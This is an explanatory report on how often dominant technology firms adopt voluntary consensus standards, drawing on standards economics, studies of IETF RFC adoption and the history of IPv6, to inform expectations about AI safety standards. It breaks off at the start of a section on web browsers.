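# How Often Dominant Technology Firms Follow Consensus Standards, and What It Suggests for AI Safety Standards

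## What consensus standards are, and what counts as following one

A technical standard is a written specification or rule that many parties apply in the same way. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the signals a laptop uses to join a Wi-Fi network, and the steps a factory follows to track its effect on the environment. A typical laptop implements between 250 and 500 compatibility standards, according to an estimate cited in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011).

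The formal definition of a standard comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a document that was settled by consensus and approved by a recognised body, and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use.

A consensus standard comes out of an open or multi-firm process, and no single company imposes it. Adobe, by contrast, developed the PDF file format by itself, and PDF became a standard only because so many people used it. Contreras (2017), in *A Tale of Two Layers*, calls such formats de facto standards. The difference matters when counting how often dominant firms follow standards, because a firm needs no persuading to follow its own. A dominant firm here is one with so large a share of users that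 its choice largely decides whether a standard works.

### Who writes standards, and how they agree

Several hundred standards bodies run these processes. The most formal include ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Europe's formal bodies include CEN and CENELEC, which work together on many subjects. The groups that develop internet standards are less formal. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the protocols that carry internet traffic, has no formal membership, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for the web. Firms also set up consortia, such as the USB Forum, around a single technology. Farrell and Simcoe note that some bodies charge high fees and admit only a select group of firms.

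Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) defines consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantial issue, so unanimity is not required. Standards bodies assess consensus in different ways. ISO and the IEC hold a ballot, and for their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC (1994) required approval from 75 per cent of the national bodies voting. In the IETF, the chair of a working group judges whether there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the people in the room to hum. *Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) quotes IETF guidance that 51 per cent is too little and 99 per cent is more than enough. The W3C looks for substantial support and no sustained objection, though a chair may record a decision over dissent so that work can continue.

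Governments consider how a standard was developed as well as how the vote went. US federal agencies must normally use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards written only for government, under rules set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* applies the term only to bodies with open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal.

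This bargaining affects what the standard says. While the IETF was standardising QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, some network operators wanted it to expose information to their networks, and privacy advocates and some implementers objected. They settled on a small, optional feature called the "spin bit". Farrell and Simcoe find more generally that groups that cannot agree often publish a partial standard, or one with room for each vendor's own options. Nottingham warns of consensus by exhaustion, where the people willing to stay longest get to decide.

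### Why adoption is voluntary

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to implement it. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance with a standard is not mandatory, and a document that does bind is called a "technical regulation". Regulation 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024) likewise defines a standard as a specification with which compliance is not compulsory. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) takes the same position on the IETF's own standards, disclaiming any attempt to mandate or police their use. People who claim to follow one should follow it as written, but they need not make the claim.

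Nottingham (2024) defends voluntary adoption in *There Are No Standards Police*, whose title is engineers' stock reply to newcomers who expect enforcement. He argues that compulsory adoption would raise the stakes of every drafting decision, and businesses and governments would fight harder to steer the result. When adoption is voluntary, a poor specification can simply fail, and many do. He estimates that for every success such as HTTP, hundreds of documents have not caught on. Competition law also favors voluntary adoption. Rivals can cooperate inside a standards body without risking antitrust enforcement only if they follow certain rules, and one of the most important is that the body must not force anyone to adopt the standard.

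There is still pressure to follow standards. Someone who runs a website has little choice but to follow the standards that browsers follow. A legislature or regulator can issue a mandate, a law or order that requires the standard or its function. Europe also has harmonised standards, which fall between voluntary and mandatory. A European body writes them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the law, which the Commission describes as shifting the burden of proof onto the authorities.

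A dominant firm faces the least market pressure because other firms have to match it. Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, argues that power over standards lies in implementing them, and that its purest form is refusing to do so. He recalls an engineer from a very large technology company saying publicly that its product would not implement a specification, clearly implying that the working group need not bother to adopt it. Refusal is usually quieter. Reviewers give the specification low priority, the finished standard never reaches the product, or the scope shrinks until little of use remains. Nottingham adds that engineers often have very good reasons for declining, so a refusal is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

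### Interoperability and conduct

How much a firm loses by refusing a standard depends on what the standard is for. An interoperability standard lets different firms' products work together. A phone from one maker can connect to a router from another because both follow the same Wi-Fi specification, and a phone that didn't follow it would be hard to sell. A conduct standard limits what a firm does, mainly for the benefit of others. For example, the Forest Stewardship Council's label on printer paper means that the paper comes from sustainable sources and that outside certifiers have checked the supply chain. The paper company pays for this, and a rival that doesn't follow the standard makes paper that prints just as well.

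Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, makes nearly the same distinction, between "network" and "enforced" standards. A network standard may need an institution to establish it, but firms then follow it out of self-interest. An enforced standard needs a regulator, certifier or large customer to keep holding firms to it. Both kinds are common. Farrell and Simcoe put compatibility standards at roughly 43 per cent of all American National Standards, with much of the rest covering safety and performance measurement.

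Some standards are hard to classify as either network or conduct standards. Cihon counts ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, as a network standard, while Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, list it among standards that reduce harm to others. This report treats it as a conduct standard because it constrains how a firm looks after information, largely for the sake of the people and businesses the information concerns. Customers also reward firms for following it, and cloud providers including Amazon, Google and Microsoft have adopted ISO data security standards. Firms can therefore have a commercial motive to follow a conduct standard, but that motive has to come from outside the standard, in this case from customers.

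AI safety standards are mostly conduct standards. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, saw comparatively little demand for interoperability standards in advanced AI, because one company's model seldom has to connect to another's. Far more effort has gone into making AI safer and aligning rules between jurisdictions. Most of the categories that the ITU set out in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) concern how organisations manage, assess and audit their systems, and one concerns the interfaces between components. The European standards now in preparation, on matters such as risk management and human oversight, also mostly concern conduct.

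### Five outcomes and a date

A dominant firm has more options than adopting or rejecting a standard. For example, a standards body might publish a format for exporting photo libraries so that people can move their pictures between online services. The service with the most users would then have to decide how to respond.

| Outcome | What the firm has done by the judging date | The photo service |
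|---|---|---|
| Complies | Ships the standard's full function by default | Any user can export pictures, albums and dates in the agreed format |
| Complies in part | Ships a subset, or meets the wording without delivering the function | Exports the pictures but drops the albums and dates |
| Forks | Ships its own incompatible version, or a rival standard for the same purpose | Exports to a format that only its own apps can read |
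| Stalls | Delays adoption, or the drafting itself, past the date | Announced the feature long ago and has not released it |
| Ignores | Neither adopts nor replaces the standard, or signals compliance that does not exist | Does nothing, or displays the standard's logo with no working export behind it |

The same outcomes apply to conduct standards. Suppose the agreed rule required photo services to erase a picture within 30 days of a user's request. A firm that forked would instead publish its own deletion policy and deadline. A firm that hid the picture but kept the file on its servers would comply in part at best.

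The words "by default" matter because a function that only experts know how to switch on changes little for everyone else. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) likewise counts an internet protocol as not deployed if devices support it but nobody has enabled it. A firm still complies if it omits a feature that the standard marks as optional, such as the spin bit in QUIC. Distinguishing stalling from ignoring takes more judgement, and depends on whether the firm has promised to adopt the standard or visibly begun work on it.

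Each firm gets one verdict per standard, as of a single date. That date is the one the firm agreed to or, if it agreed to none, five years after the standard's publication. The firm's later actions are recorded separately and do not change the verdict. For example, if a photo service announced an export feature in year three without naming a date, and shipped it in year seven, the verdict is that it stalled, with a note that it complied two years late. If a firm holds up the drafting, there may be no publication date to count from, and a verdict is then possible only if there is an agreed deadline.

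The five-year cutoff is a choice, and a fairly strict one. Thaler and Aboba say that nobody can call a protocol a failure until enough time has passed, and they suggest five to ten years for an average protocol. A ten-year cutoff would turn some stalls into compliance, but it would also exclude most recent cases, and ten years is a long wait for anyone relying on the standard. Under the current rule, a firm that promises to ship in two years but takes three has stalled, while a rival that promises no date and takes four has complied. This odd result comes from holding firms to dates that other people have planned around.

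### Base rates and reference classes

With enough of these verdicts, a forecaster can calculate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. The base rate gives a starting estimate for a new case, before the forecaster considers what is special about it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a record holds 20 pairings of a dominant firm with a standard, and that firms complied in 6 of the 10 involving interoperability standards and 2 of the 10 involving conduct standards. Someone estimating whether a large company will follow a new safety standard would get a base rate of 40 per cent from the whole record and 20 per cent from the conduct standards alone.

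The smaller class looks more like the new case, but its rate is more sensitive to individual verdicts. Changing a single conduct verdict from "complies in part" to "complies" would raise its rate from 20 to 30 per cent, but would raise the rate for the whole record only from 40 to 45. There is no formula for weighing similarity against the number of cases. The base rate is also only a starting point for the forecast. If a law backs the new standard and none backed the old ones, there is reason to go higher than 20 per cent.

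AI standards have to be assessed indirectly because they have so little history. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, dates from 2023, so a firm that named no date for adopting it would not be judged until 2028, five years later. According to the ITU, a traditional standards body often takes 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication, so for a standard proposed today, the same judgement would be about six and a half to eight years away.

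In the meantime, there is little direct evidence of adoption. Roberts and Ziosi turned to interviews partly because no public dataset shows who has adopted which standards. Their interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards, except for some early use of ISO/IEC 42001. The ITU has said much the same, but it cites Roberts and Ziosi, so it adds no independent evidence. Fifty interviews can make it credible that adoption is rare, but they cannot give a rate or show whether the largest firms behave differently from the rest. With older standards, the dates have already passed, and what the firms shipped is largely on public record.

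## What economic theory predicts about when a dominant firm adopts

Since the 1980s economists have modelled why a firm would make its product work with a competitor's. Most of their models concern interoperability standards, and they suggest that the firm with the most users often has the least to gain from adopting one. Conduct standards need a separate analysis because they lack the network effects those models depend on.

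### Network effects and the adoption game

That force is the network effect, which makes a product worth more to each user when more people use it or something compatible with it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe direct and indirect versions. A telephone gains value directly from each new subscriber, who is one more person to call. A computer gains value indirectly, because a popular machine attracts more software. If two firms' phones can call each other, the customers of both belong to one network, so compatibility determines how large a network each firm can offer.

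Network effects can also keep a whole industry on an old standard. Suppose two firms use the old standard, and each would do better on a new one as long as the other moved too. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that the industry can't get stuck if both firms know they share this preference, because one can switch knowing the other will follow. If each is unsure how much the other wants to switch, both may wait, and the industry can stay on the worse standard. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

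Existing users make the problem worse. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), users move gradually, and the early movers are hurt most because they have few people to connect to. Some firms may therefore stall on a new standard even if they like it, because they are waiting for others to go first. *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2013) models internet upgrades in a similar way. Each network upgrades once it can reach enough others that have done so, so a government could start a cascade by persuading a well-chosen few.

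Firms may also disagree about which standard to adopt. In a simple game that Farrell and Simcoe describe, two firms each prefer their own technology. If they use different technologies, each earns B. If they settle on one, each earns a larger amount, C, and the firm whose technology is chosen also earns a private bonus, D. Suppose B is 4 and C is 6. A firm earns more by accepting its rival's technology (6) than by using its own alone (4), so the firms should agree in the end. They have little to fight over if D is 1, but if D is 10, the winner gets 16 and both will fight hard. The bonus can come from patents, a head start in building products, or avoiding an expensive upgrade for existing customers.

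### Four paths to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe identify four ways that firms reach compatibility, and a dominant firm has reasons to like each of them in different circumstances.

Firms can compete to set a standard in the market, in what is called a standards war. Each tries to sign up early users and convince everyone else that it will win. A dominant firm should prefer a war when one winner is likely to take most of the market, since its existing users and products give it an advantage. Sony, for example, put a Blu-ray player in its PlayStation console to help the video format beat HD-DVD. Wars also make buyers hesitate, as when the announcement of a rival format called DIVX temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD.

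Negotiating in a standards body is slower than fighting a standards war, and researchers have measured long delays at the IETF, but theory predicts that negotiation produces agreement more often. Negotiation is also common. Consortia wrote 44 per cent of the compatibility standards in a typical laptop, formal bodies wrote 36 per cent and single companies wrote 20 per cent. A dominant firm has most to gain from a committee when outside developers may not build products for its platform because they fear it could later raise the price of access. Handing the interface to a standards body makes the firm's promise of openness more credible, and Xerox researchers did this with Ethernet, a technology for connecting computers. A firm whose rivals are ahead in building products for a new standard may also join the committee to try to delay the standard.

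A dominant firm can instead impose a standard and let others follow. AT&T long set the rules for connecting equipment to the US telephone network, and Apple has kept tight control over iPhone applications. Imposing a standard is quick, and it should appeal to any firm whose users are essential to other firms. Sometimes the leader is a customer. Walmart helped to standardise radio identification tags by committing to one specification, which its suppliers could not ignore.

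Finally, firms can keep separate systems and link them with converters, as an adapter links a phone to another maker's charger. Users can also join several systems at once, as shops do when they accept several payment cards. Economists call this multi-homing. A dominant firm may welcome a converter that gives its customers access to a rival's products and resist one that gives the rival's customers access to its own. Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, and Nintendo blocked it with intellectual property rights in a chip inside each game. Katz and Shapiro explain that converters worry large firms in particular because any firm can veto a joint standard, but a small firm can build an adapter without asking. People who use both a dominant firm's system and a rival's have less reason to demand that the two connect, but they can also leave the dominant firm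 more easily.

### A firm with 70 per cent of users

An example with invented numbers illustrates why a large firm might use its veto in Katz and Shapiro's model. Two video-calling services, one with 70 million users and the other with 30 million, do not connect to each other. People pay more for a service that reaches more people, so the large firm makes an annual profit of $7 per user, or $490 million in total, while its rival makes $3 per user, or $90 million.

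Now suppose that both firms adopt a common standard, at no cost. Calling becomes more useful, and the total number of users grows from 100 million to 120 million. But the large firm no longer has a better network to sell, so in the model the two firms split the market evenly and each earns $6 per user, or $360 million a year. The large firm earns $130 million a year less than before, while its rival earns $270 million more.

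These figures come from a formula in which a firm earns A + v(y) − z per user. Here A is the most that anyone would pay for the service without any network, v(y) is the value of a network of y users, and z is the total number of users of both services. The formula subtracts z because firms have to lower prices to attract less keen customers. Users are in millions, money is in units of 10 cents, and A = 80, v(30) = 50, v(70) = 90 and v(120) = 100. With separate networks, the large firm earns 80 + 90 − 100 = 70, or $7, per user, and the rival earns 80 + 50 − 100 = 30, or $3. With a common standard, each earns 80 + 100 − 120 = 60, or $6. In equilibrium, each firm's number of users in millions equals its earnings per user in units of 10 cents.

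Users also gain from the standard, by $220 million a year in this example, so the large firm is the only loser. Several things could change its mind:

| Situation | Large firm's profit if it stays separate | Large firm's profit if it joins | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | $490m | $360m | Stay separate |
| Certain annual fine of $200m for staying out | $290m | $360m | Join |
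| 50 per cent chance of the same fine | $390m on average | $360m | Stay separate |
| Earns $3 a year on a complementary product from everyone it can reach | $700m | $720m | Join |
| Rival pays it $200m a year to join | $490m | $560m | Join |

A dominant firm that would lose $130 million by joining a standard may still join if it faces a fine for staying out, sells a complementary product, or receives a payment from its rival. A fine works only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $130 million. The complementary product might be a camera that works with any service on the standard. The firm can sell the camera to 70 million people if the networks are separate and to 120 million if they connect, and the profit on the extra sales exceeds the lost profit on calls. A payment works because the rival gains more than the dominant firm loses, though competing firms may be unable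 to arrange one.

The result depends heavily on the even split. If earnings stayed at $6 per user, the large firm would break even by keeping about 68 per cent of the larger market, which it might do through its brand or people's habits. Rosero Abad, Bekkers and Raiteri (2026), in *Open standards, closed standards or vertical integration?*, compared the histories of electric vehicles, game consoles, card payments and home computers. They found that markets that began under one integrated firm tended to open up, and that the early leader was likely to keep its lead. A dominant firm may therefore lose less from openness than the model implies. But they also found that successful open standards often needed regulation or a strong commitment from a dominant firm.

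Economists disagree about whether governments should intervene. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) conclude that firms, especially dominant ones with many existing users, probably choose incompatibility too often. Vanberg (2005), in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives*, expects markets to reach a balance between compatibility and variety without intervention, and doubts that compulsory compatibility would do better.

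### How firms behave in committees

Evidence from inside a standards body complicates the point about complementary products. In *Competition–cooperation interplay during multifirm technology coordination*, Ranganathan, Ghosh and Rosenkopf (2018) studied 115 firms over 14 years in three committees of INCITS, a US information technology standards body. The committees wrote specifications for connecting disks and other devices to computers. They collected 31,406 emails and the votes on 254 ballots, and measured a firm's support for a standard by the tone of its emails, using software that compares the shares of positive and negative words.

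A broad range of complementary products had no clear effect on support by itself, but it reduced support among firms whose technology, judged by the patents they cited, overlapped heavily with other members'. When the measure combining overlap and product range rose by one standard deviation, positive tone fell by 0.28 standard deviations. Firms with similar overlap but more competitors in their product markets were more supportive.

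Ranganathan and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A firm that sells the whole system profits from being the only source of parts that work together, and a standard lets customers buy each part elsewhere. In the video-calling example, the firm wanted to join because it could sell cameras to more people. If the standard also let ten other companies sell cameras to its existing customers, that gain could disappear. So it matters whether a standard brings a firm's other products more buyers or more competitors.

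Email tone is a weak guide to what a firm will ship. Firms with more assets sounded more positive and firms with more revenue sounded less positive, but the two measures are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate, so the study does not show that dominance itself reduces support. In the ballots, votes were more united when a few firms had many alliances and others had few, and agreement was less likely when several firms were well connected. Ranganathan and colleagues also point out that a firm that cannot stop a standard may still take part to delay it and gain time to adjust.

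### Why conduct standards are a different game

Farrell and Simcoe observe that standards bodies rely on persuasion and network effects because adoption is voluntary. For a conduct standard, these bodies can rely only on persuasion.

Suppose the two video-calling firms are considering a safety rule. Each firm that follows it would spend $20 million a year and spare other people $50 million of harm. Society gains $30 million each time a firm adopts the rule, but the firm loses $20 million whatever its rival does. An interoperability standard becomes more attractive to a firm when its rival adopts it, but this rule does not. The rival's adoption may even make the rule less attractive, because if the rule slows down new products, a firm that ignores it gains an advantage over one that complies.

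Breaches of a conduct standard are also harder to see. Users notice an incompatible product the first time they try to connect it, but a firm can skip a safety test for years without any customer knowing. This tempts firms to adopt the standard's wording without following it, and makes them less likely to be fined.

There are exceptions, and some favor large firms. Customers may insist on a standard, as business customers do with information security. If an accident at one firm drove customers away from the whole industry, the firm with 70 per cent of them would have the most to lose. A large firm can also spread fixed costs over more users, so a cost of $20 million comes to about 29 cents per user for the large firm and 67 cents for its rival. A dominant firm might therefore support a law that binds everyone while declining to follow the same rule alone.

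### Predictions

With this many forces, it is easy to explain almost any decision after the event. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Intel and the USB connector. One study treats Intel's decision to share the technology as a way of encouraging useful products, while another argues that Intel manipulated a later version to hold back competitors. The theory is therefore most useful if it is pinned down before looking at the cases:

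- Dominant firms should fork or stall on interoperability standards that would let users leave easily, and smaller rivals should adopt them sooner. Frequent early and full compliance by dominant firms, with no law or sales gain behind it, would count against the theory.
- The same firm should comply with some standards and resist others, depending on what each does to sales of its other products. If a firm treats every standard alike, its culture or engineering capacity may matter more than these incentives.
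- Long stalls should end when the payoffs change, for example through a mandate, a large customer or a loss of users. The passage of time should matter much less.
- Without outside pressure, conduct standards should have lower rates of full compliance than interoperability standards. Partial compliance and empty signals should be most common where outsiders cannot check.
- Mandates should work when the expected penalty is larger than what the firm would lose by complying. Small or unlikely fines should change little, even when the law is clear.

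## Large samples: how many published standards are ever used

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often standards are used, because people remember the standards that succeeded or started a fight. Researchers can instead draw a random sample of internet standards and check what happened to each one. The IETF publishes these standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which began in 1969 and now contains thousands of documents. Only some RFCs are standards. Those on the "standards track" define protocols, and most start as Proposed Standards. Other RFCs contain background information, experiments or opinion.

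Estimates made without counting tend to be pessimistic. Nottingham estimated that there were hundreds of failures for every success like HTTP. Levä and Suomi state in their 2013 workshop paper, *Framework for analyzing feasibility of Internet protocols*, that most IETF protocols miss their goals because too few people adopt them.

### The 60 per cent figure

Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, reported a higher success rate, about 60 per cent, in a random sample of 200 standards-track RFCs. Sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 67 per cent.

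Guérin counted a protocol as a success if its target audience had widely adopted it, a much lower bar than matching HTTP. A protocol for the routers inside large networks can succeed even if ordinary users never hear of it, which probably explains much of the gap between 60 per cent and Nottingham's estimate. Guérin also set no deadline, so a protocol that took fifteen years to spread counts the same as one that took two. The rate of success within five years must therefore be lower than 60 per cent, by an unknown amount.

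Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, studied fewer documents more closely. He drew 20 of the 209 RFCs from 2018 at random, asked their authors whether anyone had implemented and used them, and rated how widely each had spread.

| Deployment | RFCs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | TLS 1.3, which encrypts web connections |
| Medium | 6 | An extension to a protocol that routers use to find paths |
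| Some | 3 | Advice to drop two obsolete encryption methods from Kerberos, a login system |
| One implementation | 3 | A way of storing encryption keys, used by a single software library |
| Unknown | 4 | A data model for setting up private networks |
| Not applicable | 1 | An opinion piece on the internet's naming system |

Nine of the 15 RFCs with a known rating reached medium or high, which is also 60 per cent. The agreement is partly luck, because the share would be 47 per cent if none of the four unknowns had reached medium or high and 68 per cent if all of them had. Only eight of the 20 were Proposed Standards, and five of those reached medium or high. Huitema rated all of them within about three years of publication, and he warns that the sample is too small for exact ratios.

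A success rate overstates how often standards change what firms do if it counts standards that describe what firms were already doing. One of the three highly deployed RFCs, for example, describes CUBIC, a method that computers use to avoid overloading a network. Engineers defined it in 2005 and soon built it into Linux. Other major operating systems also adopted it well before the IETF published its description in 2018. Some systems picked up bug fixes from the document, but they were already using CUBIC.

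The Kerberos document is the closest thing in the sample to a conduct standard. To follow it, vendors must remove old methods for the sake of security, and customers with old systems may well complain. Huitema found that vendors were removing these methods, but very slowly.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Guérin and his collaborators also built a larger dataset to find out which features are associated with success. They sampled about 450 of the roughly 2,500 RFCs that had become Proposed Standards or full Internet Standards, drawing from each of the IETF's six technical areas in proportion to its size. They labelled each RFC a success or a failure and recorded features such as whether it competed with an existing protocol. After what Guérin calls "cleanup", 251 RFCs remained. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues, 2017) gives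 the full analysis.

This was a case-control study, like a medical study that compares 100 patients who have a rare disease with 100 people who don't. Such a comparison can reveal risk factors, but not how common the disease is, because the researchers chose the proportion of patients. Similarly, the 251 RFCs can show what distinguishes successes from failures, but not how common success is.

About 61 per cent of the 251 were successes. A later study that reused the labels, *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021), reports that a rule calling every RFC a success gets an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.757. For such a rule, F1 equals 2p/(1+p), where p is the share of successes, so p is 0.61. Given the design, this can't count as a second measurement confirming the 60 per cent figure. The cleanup could also have shifted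 the share if the discarded RFCs were mostly obscure ones.

Guérin used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of success. Across the whole set, protocols did better if they made other protocols more useful. They did worse if they faced an incumbent or did not work with their own earlier version. The results differed by technical area:

| Area | Features linked to success | Features linked to failure |
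|---|---|---|
| Applications and security | Adds value to the protocols that run on top of it | Faces an incumbent or breaks compatibility; needs adoption across the whole internet |
| Internet and transport | Adds value to the protocols that run on top of it | The same two, and also requires changes to other protocols |
| Operations and routing | Improves security and the ability to handle growth | None stood out |

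An earlier study, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), found that backward compatibility was crucial to the adoption of extensions and new versions of protocols, but not of wholly new protocols, which have no existing users.

All this fits the adoption models of the 1980s, in which firms delay a change that benefits them only once others have made it. A protocol that works between any two computers largely avoids that problem.

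McQuistin and colleagues added information about each RFC's text, authors and email discussions. They had complete data for 155 of the 251 RFCs, which date from 1983 to 2011. RFCs were more likely to be used if they replaced an older RFC, if other RFCs cited them within a year, if they had no incumbent to displace, or if only the two ends of a connection had to change. RFCs with more requirement words per page, such as MUST and SHOULD, were also more likely to be used, though the evidence for this was weaker. RFCs that might require the whole internet to change were less likely to be used.

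In a sample of 155 RFCs, having an author from Cisco, Huawei or Ericsson did not significantly predict deployment. A large vendor's backing might still matter, because the sample is too small to detect a modest effect and a firm can employ an RFC's author without shipping the protocol.

The extra features improved the predictions a lot. Given one deployed and one undeployed RFC, a model using only the earlier features ranked them correctly about 62 per cent of the time, and the best new model did so 84 per cent of the time. Some of the gain may not carry over to new standards, because with 177 candidate features for 155 RFCs, some could fit by chance, and first-year citations aren't known when a standard is published. RFCs with an author in Asia appeared less successful, but there were only 17 of them, and McQuistin and colleagues suggest that the labels may be biased toward the internet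 of North America and Europe.

### IPv6 after thirty years

IPv6 is the hardest test for these predictors. Every device on the internet needs an address, and the older system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion 32-bit addresses. In December 1995 the IETF published IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses are practically unlimited. But it offered little else of value, did not work with IPv4, required changes to other protocols and needed adoption across the internet. In Guérin's model, IPv6 had a 1.5 per cent chance of success. A hypothetical version that could spread gradually, work with IPv4 and leave other protocols alone had a 75 per cent chance. Guérin doubted that anyone could have built it, because longer addresses force other protocols to change.

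The low estimate looked right for years, but IPv6 use has roughly doubled since 2020. Until 2009 few of the million most popular websites supported IPv6, and many of those that did were slower over it. CircleID's *Technology adoption in the internet* (2020) put IPv6 use at under a quarter of internet users and reported that growth had almost stopped. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (Michaelson, 2026) reported in April that about half of Google's users now reach it over IPv6. In Brazil the share of users with IPv6 reached 60 per cent in October, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

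IPv6 adoption in China is much higher when measured by users than by traffic. China has set national targets for IPv6, and 77 per cent of its internet users were active on it by the end of 2025, according to 宫 (2026), *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. But IPv6 carried only about 35 per cent of China's traffic in June 2026, largely because fixed networks lag far behind mobile ones.

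IPv6 has probably succeeded by Guérin's definition, or soon will. One unlikely success does not refute a model, especially one without a time limit for adoption. With a cutoff of five or even ten years, IPv6 stalled nearly everywhere.

Guérin attributes the turnaround to changes in costs and benefits. IPv4 addresses ran out and began to cost money, governments issued mandates, and IPv6 became as fast as IPv4. CircleID's 2020 article disputes that the address shortage was a cause, because engineers were very good at making IPv4 addresses go further. Both accounts may hold for different firms. Many operators could put off the change by sharing addresses, and it became urgent only for those that ran out of ways to share.

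CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*, from September 2026, reports an Internet Society analysis of 5.3 million website hosts. The share supporting both IPv4 and IPv6 rose from 41 per cent in January 2022 to 54 per cent in August 2026. Much of the rise came from companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Google Cloud, which can give customers IPv6 without the website's owner deciding anything. For decades, adoption had depended on millions of separate decisions, and it sped up once a few firms changed their defaults.

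A single firm can adopt a standard early in one product and late in another. Google's main services have long worked over IPv6, and Google counts the visitors who use it. But Google did not let customers of its Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs software across many machines, drop private IPv4 addresses altogether until November 2026, and then only as a preview on some types of machine. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* that large AI clusters can use up their private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power. Google made the change when its customers had a reason to want it, much as the theory predicts.

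### Slower standards and higher stakes

McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to published RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. Huitema's 2018 sample averaged 1,172 days, more than three times the average for a similar sample from 1998. Working group discussion took up about 80 per cent of that time. RFCs now go through more drafts and more often have to fit with older RFCs, though they have not grown longer. McQuistin and colleagues found no measure of complexity that correlated strongly with the delay.

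Commercial conflict explains part of an earlier slowdown. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe studied IETF drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, when the internet became a business. For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on its discussion list that belonged to commercial organisations.

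Simcoe used RFCs outside the standards track as a control, because commercial groups may also have had harder technical problems than academic ones. These RFCs go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but the IETF does not endorse them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. Extra delay that affects only standards therefore probably comes from conflict over who gains.

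Each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the control documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to roughly eight months. Other versions of the analysis gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. The effect was largest for applications, where new protocols were most likely to affect products that firms already sold.

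Simcoe's result supports the idea that firms fight over standards because the winner gains something. It cannot show whether the largest firms cause the delays, because the measure does not distinguish among commercial participants. In Simcoe's model, some delay improves the standard, and only part of it comes from firms holding out for their own technology.

### Lost drafts and missing firms

Delay also matters because many proposals never get through it. Of the 3,521 drafts that working groups received in Simcoe's period, only about 48 per cent became RFCs of any kind. Simcoe analysed in detail the 2,601 that went through at least one revision:

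| Outcome | Drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Became a Proposed Standard | 1,053 | 40% |
| Became another kind of RFC | 553 | 21% |
| Expired | 933 | 36% |
| Still unresolved in 2008 | 62 | 2% |

Guérin's 60 per cent covers only the first group. Participants told Simcoe that expired drafts were often failed standards. If all 933 expired drafts were failures, and 60 per cent of the Proposed Standards succeeded, about 32 per cent of the attempts ended in wide use. Adding the drafts that nobody revised lowers this to about 22 per cent. Both figures are rough and probably too low, because some drafts expire when their authors merge them into others. Huitema calls the omission of abandoned drafts "survivor bias" and suggests sampling them to learn why they were abandoned, including whether a faction had blocked a good idea. Guérin's success rate also leaves out any proposal that a dominant firm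 defeated at the draft stage.

For published standards, the labels record whether people use a protocol but not which firms do. Suppose 40 small photo services adopted a common export format and the largest one refused. A rater could label the format a success by counting services or a failure by counting users, but neither label would record the refusal. A protocol can also fail because nobody needed it, and this counts against the standard even though no dominant firm resisted.

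The 60 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often dominant firms comply with standards. It also comes almost entirely from interoperability standards, which firms have more reason to follow than conduct standards. Measuring compliance requires checking what particular firms ship. Web browsers are a good place to start, because a few companies make nearly all of them and anyone can test whether they follow the standards.

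## Web browsers: forks, rival bodies and conformance scores

Every web browser has an engine, the software that turns a page's code into text, pictures and buttons on screen. If two engines treat the same code differently, a page that works in one browser may break in another. Three engines now handle nearly all web use: Google's Chromium (in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge), Apple's WebKit (in Safari) and Mozilla's Gecko (in Firefox). Microsoft and then Google have dominated the browser market. Internet Explorer had more than 90 per cent of users in the early 2000s, and Chrome, which overtook it in 2012, now has roughly two thirds.

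### Internet Explorer and the standards it half supported

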